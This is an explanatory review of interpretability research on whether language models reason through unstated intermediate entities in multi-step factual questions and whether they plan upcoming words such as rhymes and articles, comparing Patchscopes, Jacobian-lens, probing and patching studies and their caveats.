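*Don Quixote* → Miguel de Cervantes → Spain → Madrid → Europe

The novel is the subject, Europe is the answer, and the three unstated names in between are bridge entities. Each arrow is a relation that leads from one entity to the next:

eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ)

Here e₀ is the subject, r₀ is "author of", and e₄ is the answer, Europe. The prompt determines the answer, so that information is present in the input from the start, but it may become readable only at a later layer.

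### The hypothesis of layer order

The simplest hypothesis is that a network resolves facts one after another, each in a deeper layer than the last. If so, Cervantes should become readable in an earlier layer than Spain, and Spain earlier than Madrid.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues asked whether models take such unspoken steps at all ("multi-hop" means taking several factual steps). Eden Biran and colleagues studied the timing of these steps in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). When they copied activations from deeper layers back into shallower ones and let the model continue, it answered more multi-step questions correctly. They concluded that the bridge entity often becomes available too late for the remaining layers to look up the next fact.

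Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) review this and related evidence in *Layer-Order Inversion* and find it narrow, because most of it came from two-step questions with fixed templates or from models finetuned on artificial facts. They also cite a study in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

For their own test they used MQuAKE, a collection of questions that take up to four steps to answer. It includes several natural wordings of each question and lists the intermediate facts. They gave the questions to two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and also asked about each fact separately. Even when a model answered all the single-fact questions correctly, it often failed to combine the facts. The table uses their counts and includes only questions for which the model got every fact right.

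| Steps | GPT-J-6B: full question correct | Llama 3 8B: full question correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
| 3 | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| 4 | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

The main results on layer order come only from the questions that the models got right.

### Turning an activation into text

To find out when each entity becomes readable, Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses the language model itself as the decoder, so there is no probe to train. For the *Don Quixote* prompt, it would work like this:

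1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation at one layer and one position.
2. Give the model a second prompt that contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder "x".
3. Replace the activation at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing.
4. Check whether the text it writes names Cervantes, Spain, Madrid or Europe.

The examples lead the model to describe whatever entity the placeholder seems to stand for. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure three times per question and recorded the shallowest layer at which each entity appeared in the text. They read at the last token of the subject and the last token of the question.

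This decoder is much more powerful than a weighted sum, so its readings may include information that the saved activation doesn't contain. For example, a good description of *Don Quixote* mentions Cervantes and Spain. If the activation identifies only the novel, the model may retrieve the author while writing the description, and the reading would wrongly suggest that the original run had already done so. This effect should make bridge entities at the subject seem to appear too early, so it can't by itself explain why an answer appears before them.

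### The answer at layer 4

The table compares the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity can be read at the subject with the average earliest layer at which the answer can be read at the last token. Both averages are unfiltered.

| Model | Steps | First bridge at the subject | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
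| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The answer comes before the first bridge only in the last row. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and they also use the term when the answer appears before a later bridge. In three-step questions, for example, Llama 3's answer appeared at layer 4.64 and the second bridge at layer 7.41.

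At the last token alone, the answer and bridges appeared in the exact reverse of the order of the steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared there at layer 4.24, the third bridge at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks, because the bridges don't have to pass through the last token. The model could look up Spain and Madrid at other positions and use attention to move only the result to the last token.

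Averages can also hide what happens in individual questions, so Liu and colleagues compared the first bridge and the answer within each Llama 3 question where both were readable.

| Steps | Questions | Answer strictly earlier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 31.5% to 43.3% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 38.9% to 53.1% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 61.0% to 77.4% |

So a few extreme cases can't account for the four-step result. In the same table, the two-step averages show no inversion, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual questions. If the earliest layers for the two entities were random and unrelated, each entity would come first about half of the time, apart from ties. The two-step and three-step figures are low enough that noise could produce many of the inversions, but symmetrical noise wouldn't raise the four-step figure to 70%.

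### Noisy readings in shallow layers

The earliest layer at which an answer can be read is easily distorted by chance, because a single false reading in a shallow layer is enough to set it. Suppose each shallow reading independently had a 2% chance of matching the answer by coincidence. With three readings per layer, the first five layers would produce at least one false match in 26% of questions.

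Liu and colleagues recognised this risk. They note that Patchscopes often writes more or less random text when the activation comes from a shallow layer, and that such text may happen to name a common country or city. As a check, they scored how similar each generated text was to the original question. A global filter removed the 90% of texts with the lowest similarity in the whole dataset, and a local filter did the same within each question. For four-step questions in Llama 3, this changed the average earliest layers as follows:

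| Entity and position | No filter | Global filter | Local filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge at the subject | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.88 |
| Second bridge at the subject | 5.59 | 3.33 | 2.54 |
| Third bridge at the subject | 4.06 | 6.94 | 6.36 |
| Answer at the subject | 4.64 | 10.26 | 6.98 |
| Answer at the last token | 4.24 | 5.76 | 5.10 |

The answer still becomes readable before the first bridge in every column, but its lead shrinks from 1.37 layers to 0.78 with the local filter and 0.17 with the global filter. With either filter, the second bridge becomes readable well before both the answer and the first bridge. With the global filter, the layer at which the answer becomes readable at the subject rises from 4.64 to 10.26, so many of the early readings there came from texts that had little to do with the question.

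The filters make it unlikely that irrelevant text produces the whole effect, but they can't remove a relevant guess. In the *Don Quixote* prompt, an early activation at the last token might carry little more than the fact that the next word should be a continent. The model would then write about continents, and could name Europe by chance because there are only seven. This text would probably pass the filter because it resembles the question. One way to measure such guesses would be to read the last token of questions with the same ending but a different answer, and count how often "Europe" still appears.

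### Recalling the answer by association

The answer may also be readable early because the model retrieves it without the intermediate steps. Many texts mention *Don Quixote* alongside Spain and Europe, so a model trained to predict the next word could learn to link the novel directly to the continent.

Liu and colleagues build their own explanation around this possibility. They treat the probability of the answer as a sum over paths:

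P(answer | question) = Σ P(path | question) · P(answer | path, question)

One path goes through every bridge in turn, and another recalls the answer directly. In this account, the shallow MLP layers recall many related facts at once, and attention in the deeper layers picks out the one that answers the question. The order that earlier studies found would then be the most probable path, not the only one. This account can fit the results, but a sum over all possible paths could fit almost any order. Testing it would require predicting how much each path contributes.

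Their causal experiment, a form of patching, partly addresses this question. They added random noise to the subject's embedding, copied the resulting activation at one position and layer into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer dropped. Since the noise entered only at the subject, the copied activation differs from the normal one only in the information it received, directly or indirectly, from the subject. A large effect at the last token in a shallow layer means that information from the subject has already reached that token and that the answer depends on it.

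The answer was readable before the first bridge in Llama 3 but not in GPT-J. In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the answer more than replacing them at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject, so early activations at the last token hardly seem to matter in the model where the answer is readable early.

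Neither result isolates the answer. The experiment replaced whole activations, so the part that mattered in GPT-J may have been the subject's identity or a bridge. Liu and colleagues describe the early answer as a signal "like intuition" that can influence the final choice, but they acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis.

The bridge may also have been present all along without being detected. The study used Patchscopes at only two positions, and the model could hold Spain at a position in between, or in a form that doesn't lead it to write the word "Spain". In a strictly step-by-step network, the bridge must exist somewhere before the answer does, but a particular method may not be able to read it at the end of the subject. The study therefore shows that the order of these readings doesn't reliably match the order of computation, but it doesn't show that Llama 3 finds the answers without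 the bridges.

### The Jacobian lens

Another approach is to find activations that affect what the model does next and then change them. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction that tends to make the model produce that word later.

It starts from the effect of a very small change. If someone slightly alters the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, the final layer's activations change at that position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of a number in h and a number in the final vector. The lens uses its average:

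J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, computed one such matrix per layer from 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, a normalisation and the output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

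The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Finding bridges requires averaging over many texts, because the effect of an activation depends on the prompt. The activation for France makes the model more likely to say "Paris" in a prompt about capitals and "euro" in a prompt about currencies. These specific effects mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model mention France.

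A simpler method, the logit lens, applies the model's last steps directly to the intermediate activation, which is the same as setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. The tuned lens instead trains a separate linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output.

These decoders can show the steps of the same run in different orders. On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The researchers attribute this to the tuned lens predicting early what kind of word the answer will be and then outputting the most likely word of that kind. "Mars" sometimes appeared further down the tuned lens's list. So an answer can seem to precede its bridge because of the decoder's training. Patchscopes works differently, but it also uses a model trained to produce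 likely text, so a similar guess could affect its readings.

### Swapping the unspoken step

The Jacobian lens also provides directions for an intervention. To exchange one concept for another, the researchers take the lens vectors v_s and v_t for the two words, measure how strongly the activation contains each, and swap the two amounts. With V as the matrix whose columns are v_s and v_t, and V⁺ as its pseudoinverse, the steps are

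c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

If the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the output contained the word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the answer from 8 to 6.

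Across 50 two-step prompts, swapping in a random entity from the same category made the corresponding new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each success requires the model to apply the second step to the new entity.

But the vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", so the swap could change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the two answers and applied both kinds of swap at different depths. If the bridge swap worked by changing the answer directly, both should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, so in the prompts where it succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 used the bridge before it had the answer.

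This is the strongest evidence here for a real sequence of steps, but it covers only two-step prompts and trials in which the swap worked. Selecting those trials probably favours cases where the model relied on the bridge. In the other 30% of trials, the model may have recalled the answer more directly or stored the bridge along another direction.

### How much of the bridge the lens captures

The lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so enough of them combined could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of lens vectors can produce when added with positive weights. They usually allow up to 25 vectors.

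They then represented each bridge without the lens, by averaging the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and subtracting the average over all bridges. The J-space part explained only about 10% to 15% of the variance of the resulting vectors. They repeated the swap on 90 two-step prompts with each part separately.

| What they swapped | New answer became the first choice |
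|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the bridge's representation | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 28% |
| The rest, with the bridge's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The larger part of the representation has some effect, but nearly all of that effect depends on later layers writing the new bridge back into the J-space. A probe could therefore read a bridge very accurately from directions that have little influence on the next step.

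Removing the contents of the J-space also affected some tasks much more than others. The researchers found the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers and erased the activation's component along each. They kept the components for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so as not to delete the answer itself. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step prompts from nearly perfect to near zero, but scores on multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment classification stayed close to normal. Scores on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written working contained the intermediate results.

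### Arithmetic in order, and over unrelated words

Opus 4.5 was also tested on an arithmetic problem with two intermediate steps, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires 21, then 42, then 49. None of the three numbers was readable in the first third of the network. All three then rose through the ranking together until about 71% of the depth, where they separated and 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The researchers report that the same depths mattered for the calculation in patching experiments.

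The steps here become readable in sequence if a word must rank first to count as readable, but they might appear at almost the same layer under a looser standard, such as ranking in the top few hundred words. Liu and colleagues' measure of the earliest layer is also loose, since it requires only one mention in one generated text.

A model can also calculate on tokens unrelated to the problem, often called filler tokens. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in deeper layers, then "seven". The last layers switched to the remaining letters of "crookedly", and the copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation.

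Such results appeared in the lens far more often when the prompt included an instruction to solve the problem than when it didn't mention the problem, and more often in larger models. When the model also had to think about an unrelated topic, such as citrus fruits, the share of trials in which the computed answer ranked among the top five words somewhere in the response fell from 95% to 72%. The topic and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. The task never asked the model to output the result, so these answers were seen only through the lens.

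### Steps that the lens misses

If a step doesn't appear in the lens, that is weak evidence that the step is missing. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, so it had to track the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

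When the researchers instead asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at many positions. In one passage the count was 46 and the model answered "F". The same swap changed the answer to "S", as in "sixty". The model had access to the count in both tasks, but it used the count in a lens-readable form only in the second task.

The lens is also limited by vocabulary, because each of its vectors belongs to one token. A bridge such as "photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot". Readings and swaps both became much less reliable as the bridge's name took more tokens. The researchers built a variant that averages the model's activations just before a given word is due. In a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, this variant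 sometimes gives the answer too early.

The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense to a reader. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or whether the lens fails there because it relies on an average effect on a distant final layer.

This last limit prevents a direct comparison with layer-order inversion. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the early answer at layer 4.24 is 13% of the way through and the first bridge at layer 5.61 is 18%. The Jacobian lens gives no usable readings that early in the Claude models. The two studies are compatible if the early readings in Llama 3 reflect guesses or associations and the steps that determine the answer come later, or if small models rely on direct recall more often than large ones. It would help to decide between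 these explanations if researchers swapped the bridges in four-step questions and tested both kinds of model on the same questions.

### When the subject is a picture

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the lens to models that take images as well as text. One example shows the Canadian flag and asks for the capital of the country it represents. Canada is the bridge and Ottawa is the answer, and neither word is in the question.

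The method computes one set of average Jacobians for the part of the model that processes the image and another for the language part. Image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, so in the language part it averages over image, text and formatting tokens separately and gives each group the same weight. When reading image positions, it first subtracts the average activation for ordinary photographs, because otherwise words such as "photo" rank near the top for almost every picture.

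One of their first tests shows how much association can raise an answer's rank. They took 100 questions about photographs and read layer 32 of the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B just before it answered. The correct word ranked higher when the model was given the picture or a sentence naming the answer. But for a question about a skateboarding move, the answer "grind" ranked ninth in the whole vocabulary with a blank image and no such sentence, and the picture raised it to first. If a top-ten rank counted as a success, the reading would have succeeded before the model had any evidence to reason from.

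Huang and Wang also found that a single word often describes a concept too narrowly. For the Canadian flag, "Canada" ranked first, its Chinese name third and "Canadian" seventh. "Maple" ranked only 116th, yet it was among the five words with the largest weights when they reconstructed the activation from lens vectors. They therefore make a partial swap along a set of directions for both the original and the new concept, taking the new values from a run with the other picture and the same question. They report that these swaps can redirect answers that take several steps, and that larger sets of directions generally have stronger effects. This supports the idea that single-word swaps fail partly because they move too little of the bridge. But a larger set is also more likely to include directions that carry the answer, and the new values come from a run that was about to give the new answer.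 The stronger effect is therefore clear evidence about the bridge only at depths where swapping the answer itself does not yet work.

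## Whether words not yet written can be read

In the multi-step questions, the model had to give the answer as soon as the prompt ended, whereas a rhyme comes later. Suppose a model reads the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and continues with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". A probe at the end of the first line might predict "night" before the model has written any of the second line, for either of two reasons.

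A probe may predict a word before the model writes it because the earlier text makes that word likely. If many couplets pair "fright" with "night", a probe that can read "fright" from the activations can learn the pairing itself, even if the model has not yet selected "night". The model has a plan only if it has already selected "night" and then produces "dawn" and "end" because they lead up to it.

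Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two stages of planning. Forward planning creates an early representation of a word that comes later. Backward planning uses that representation to produce the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen require the representation to make the model write both the later word and a context in which that word fits.

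When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, it may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't influence the choice of "is", and there is no backward planning.

### How far ahead the activations are informative

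In ordinary text, activations reveal little about words more than a few tokens away. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had three large models continue passages from the Pile, a collection of general text, and trained linear probes to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

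Text can be predicted further ahead when it is more regular. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested probes on models' written reasoning. Except in tasks whose reasoning follows a repeating pattern, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that the signal weakens sharply with distance, but that it grows as more of the model's own output is added to the context. Neither the effect of repetition nor that of added context is evidence of a plan, since both would make text easier to predict even without one.

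Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, estimated the planning horizon without a probe, by measuring how much information the prompt's activations share with the model's later states. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and collect the activations at every position and in every layer except the last.
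2. Use a separately trained encoder to compress all of these into a single code from a fixed list.
3. For each new token, compress the last-layer activation that determines it into a code from another list.
4. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together across the dataset, and calculate the mutual information from the counts.

They then divided by the largest value in the comparison:

nMI(τ) = I(Z_prompt; Z_τ) / (largest I over all τ)

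Here τ = 0 is the state that determines the first new token, τ = 1 the state that determines the second, and so on.

The compression makes the counting feasible, but it also means that a drop in the measured value shows only that less information about a later state remains in a coarse summary of the prompt's activations. Without compression, those activations would contain full information about every later state that the prompt determines, however distant. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare the values only within a task and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

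One task was to continue sentences generated by an artificial grammar, in which nearby tokens strongly constrain one another. The shared information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that level by τ = 10.

In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the links of a random network of numbered nodes in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt's activations shared more information with the state for the second node than with that for the first. With four intermediate nodes, the amount of shared information stayed comparatively high along the path. The last intermediate node must be linked to the goal, so the list of links narrows it down. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the puzzle backwards from the goal.

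The horizon therefore depends on the task. Training the models to predict several tokens at once, instead of only the next one, made no consistent difference.

The activations also contained information about paths that the model never wrote. Each prompt had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, the summary of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy in the shorter task, and 1.45 times as much in the longer one. The model may evaluate several paths before selecting one. The result also means that information about a possible continuation is not enough to show that the model plans to write it.

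### A rhyme stored at the line break

Rhyming couplets allow a more direct test, because the rhyme restricts a word several tokens away but leaves open the words before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well.

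"Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it". The first line determines the sound but not the word, so the change from "rabbit" to "habit" is hard to explain as a change in the model's record of the first line. The researchers also injected one of two words into 25 other poems, and the second line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. But Maar and colleagues note that the evidence is a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

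Ma and Rui looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which appeared on average about eight tokens after the newline. In the largest models, probes at the newline clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size in Gemma 3, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

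They then patched in activations from a run with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new ending. The table gives the results of patching every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
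| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching at the newline had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in this model, changes at the last word worked well in early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Changes at the newline became effective at the same depth, peaking at 63% in layer 33. The rhyme information therefore moves from the last word to the newline.

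Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of cases. Patching any of the heads alone had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the MLPs.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the newline, but later words don't seem to depend on the newline's representation of it. The newline may encode the sound simply because it attends to the word before it, while the rest of the second line uses that word directly.

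The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also counted only whether the line rhymed with the new ending, so they did not test for backward planning. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may encode how the first line sounded but no particular word to end the second.

### Writing towards a rhyme

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues examined the words before the rhyme in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ain", and wrote first lines for each group with the help of another model. For each pair of groups, they calculated a steering vector:

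v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new group − average activation for the original group)

The steering was applied at one position, either the last word of the first line or the newline. In one example, Gemma 2 9B without steering followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

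Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would write "trick" or another word that rhymes with the missing first line. If the earlier words do lead up to the rhyme, the model should produce a rhyming word more often than chance, even without the first line. This happened in all 23 models. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that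 planning is universal in the models they tested, including those with 1 billion parameters.

The meaning of the words may also have led to the rhyme. The vector for "-ight" is an average over lines that end in words such as "light" and "night", so it may carry ideas of brightness or darkness as well as a sound. A model steered towards brightness could write "golden", which makes "light" more likely even if the model had not selected "light" in advance. The two lines of an ordinary couplet also tend to share a subject, which could have a similar effect.

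The test also doesn't show how early the rhyme starts to affect the line, since a phrase such as "in a golden" may be enough to suggest the last word. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that bring in information about the rhyme throughout the second line but usually affect the next word only near the end of the line. In four examples, patching just these two heads recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice between two continuations.

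### Fetching the rhyme when it is due

A model can rhyme without planning the line if it looks up the required sound just before the last word. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models mostly rhyme this way. They traced which features led to the rhyming word using transcoders, which are separate networks that resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

Qwen-3 14B shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line of a rhyming poem. Near the end of that line, features that signal that a line of poetry is about to end become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. This carries the rhyme features forward to the current position, where they raise the scores of words that rhyme.

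Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. In the larger models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Qwen-3 14B rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention, so the 40% figure is fairly strong evidence that those features influence the rhyme.

The intervention also changed the earlier words of the second line, but the new words didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model complete them while they continued to steer it. The new rhyme appeared about equally often after both. When they stopped steering, the original rhyme appeared in nearly 60% of the altered lines and nearly 100% of the unaltered ones. They had selected only couplets that rhymed, which inflates the second figure,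 so the difference may not be evidence of backward planning.

The models showed some signs of planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word became active shortly before the word appeared, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Strengthening such features while models continued children's stories sometimes led them to write a whole phrase that suited the word. Larger models did this more often, but few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the context to it.

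### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Forward planning of rhymes | Backward planning of rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | At the newline, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | In all models | In all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | In the larger models | Weak evidence |

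The disagreement about forward planning is mainly about definition. Ma and Rui found that the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B but found no strong effect there in Qwen3 or Llama 3, and Maar and colleagues found the same. But Maar and colleagues also count the effect of steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of planning. That word is part of the prompt, so changing its activations resembles changing the prompt. A model that looks up the rhyme sound only at the end of the second line would also change its rhyme, so the change isn't strong evidence of a plan.

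Size doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B does, while the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B apparently don't. Differences in architecture or training probably matter, but none of the studies identifies which ones.

For backward planning, the difference in method matters more. Maar and colleagues stop steering and remove the first line before they ask for the last word, so only the words of the second line can produce the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen continue to steer, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Their automatic search also missed some of the rhyme features, so the intervention may have changed only part of the representation. The vectors that Maar and colleagues used, though, may change a line's subject as well as its rhyme. Both studies include Qwen3 models, so applying each test to the other's couplets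 would help distinguish these explanations.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why backward planning might lag behind. A model has to learn both which word to aim for and how to prepare for it in each kind of text. Ordinary training may provide little incentive for this, because the preceding words always come from existing text, even when the model would have chosen them badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could increase the incentive.

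### One word ahead

The evidence for planning is clearer when the goal is only one word away. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and the correct article depends on a noun that the model hasn't written yet. On such sentences, Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Of the models in their main analysis, only the one with 14 billion parameters correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time.

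Features for the noun were active before the article. Removing them made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the more common form.

An "accountant" feature might raise the score for "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features but held all other features at their original values. The effects were much weaker, so at least part of the influence passes through other features, including those that promote a particular article. This is good evidence that a word the model is about to write affects the word before it.

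Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, report a similar mechanism in three models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first found a single direction in the word embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. This direction also correctly classified nearly all words whose first letter suggests the wrong article, such as "hour" and "university".

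Next, they trained a linear map that takes the activations just before the article and predicts the final activations one position later, from which the model would produce the noun. In late layers, the correct next token was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time. They then used the same map in reverse to find the direction for the noun's first sound in the activations before the article. Changing the activations along that direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer.

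These small models appear to succeed where small Qwen-3 models failed, but Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the word after it, whereas Hanna and Ameisen included sentences that the models got wrong.

The steering result may also have another explanation. The map learned from text in which the article always agrees with the next word's first sound, so its prediction of the sound may rely partly on a choice between "a" and "an" that the model has already made. Changing that direction would then change the article directly. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They put an invented word in a Chinese sentence and asked for an English translation. Changing only the sound component of the word's embedding shifted the model's preference between "a" and "an". The models can therefore use a word's sound to choose its article,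 but in this experiment the word was already in the prompt.

Maar and colleagues found that, in all 23 models, steering at the end of a question can change both the answer and the article before it, for example from "a heart" to "an eye". Their steering vector may directly raise the probability of "an" as well as "eye", so this test doesn't separate the noun's influence on the article from the vector's direct effect on it.

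### What would distinguish a plan from a forecast

To show a plan, an experiment has to change the represented goal while the prompt, and the model's record of it, stay the same. The model should then write the new goal later and choose different words on the way to it. Those words should also make the new goal more likely by themselves, once the intervention has ended and the original cue is gone:

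gain = P(new goal | altered words) − P(new goal | original words)

A positive gain would show that the altered words prepare for the goal, but the experiment would still have to rule out that the intervention produced those words directly, for instance by changing the subject of the line.

The probe studies and the estimates of shared information can't meet this standard because they change nothing in the model. Ma and Rui's patching shows that Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme stored at the newline, but it doesn't show that the model writes towards a particular word. Maar and colleagues come closest to measuring the gain in couplets, although their steering may also change the meaning.

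Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with articles largely meet the standard for a goal one word ahead. The article "an" rules out nouns that begin with a consonant sound, so writing it is a simple way to prepare for "accountant". The strongest example over a whole line is Claude 3.5 Haiku's change from "rabbit" to "habit", because the required sound stays the same.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on Gemma-3-27B. If they can find separate representations of "night" and "kite" at the newline after a first line ending in "fright", they could replace the first with the second. Both words rhyme with "fright", so the second line should stay much the same if the model stores only the sound, but should start to lead towards "kite" if the model has planned the word.
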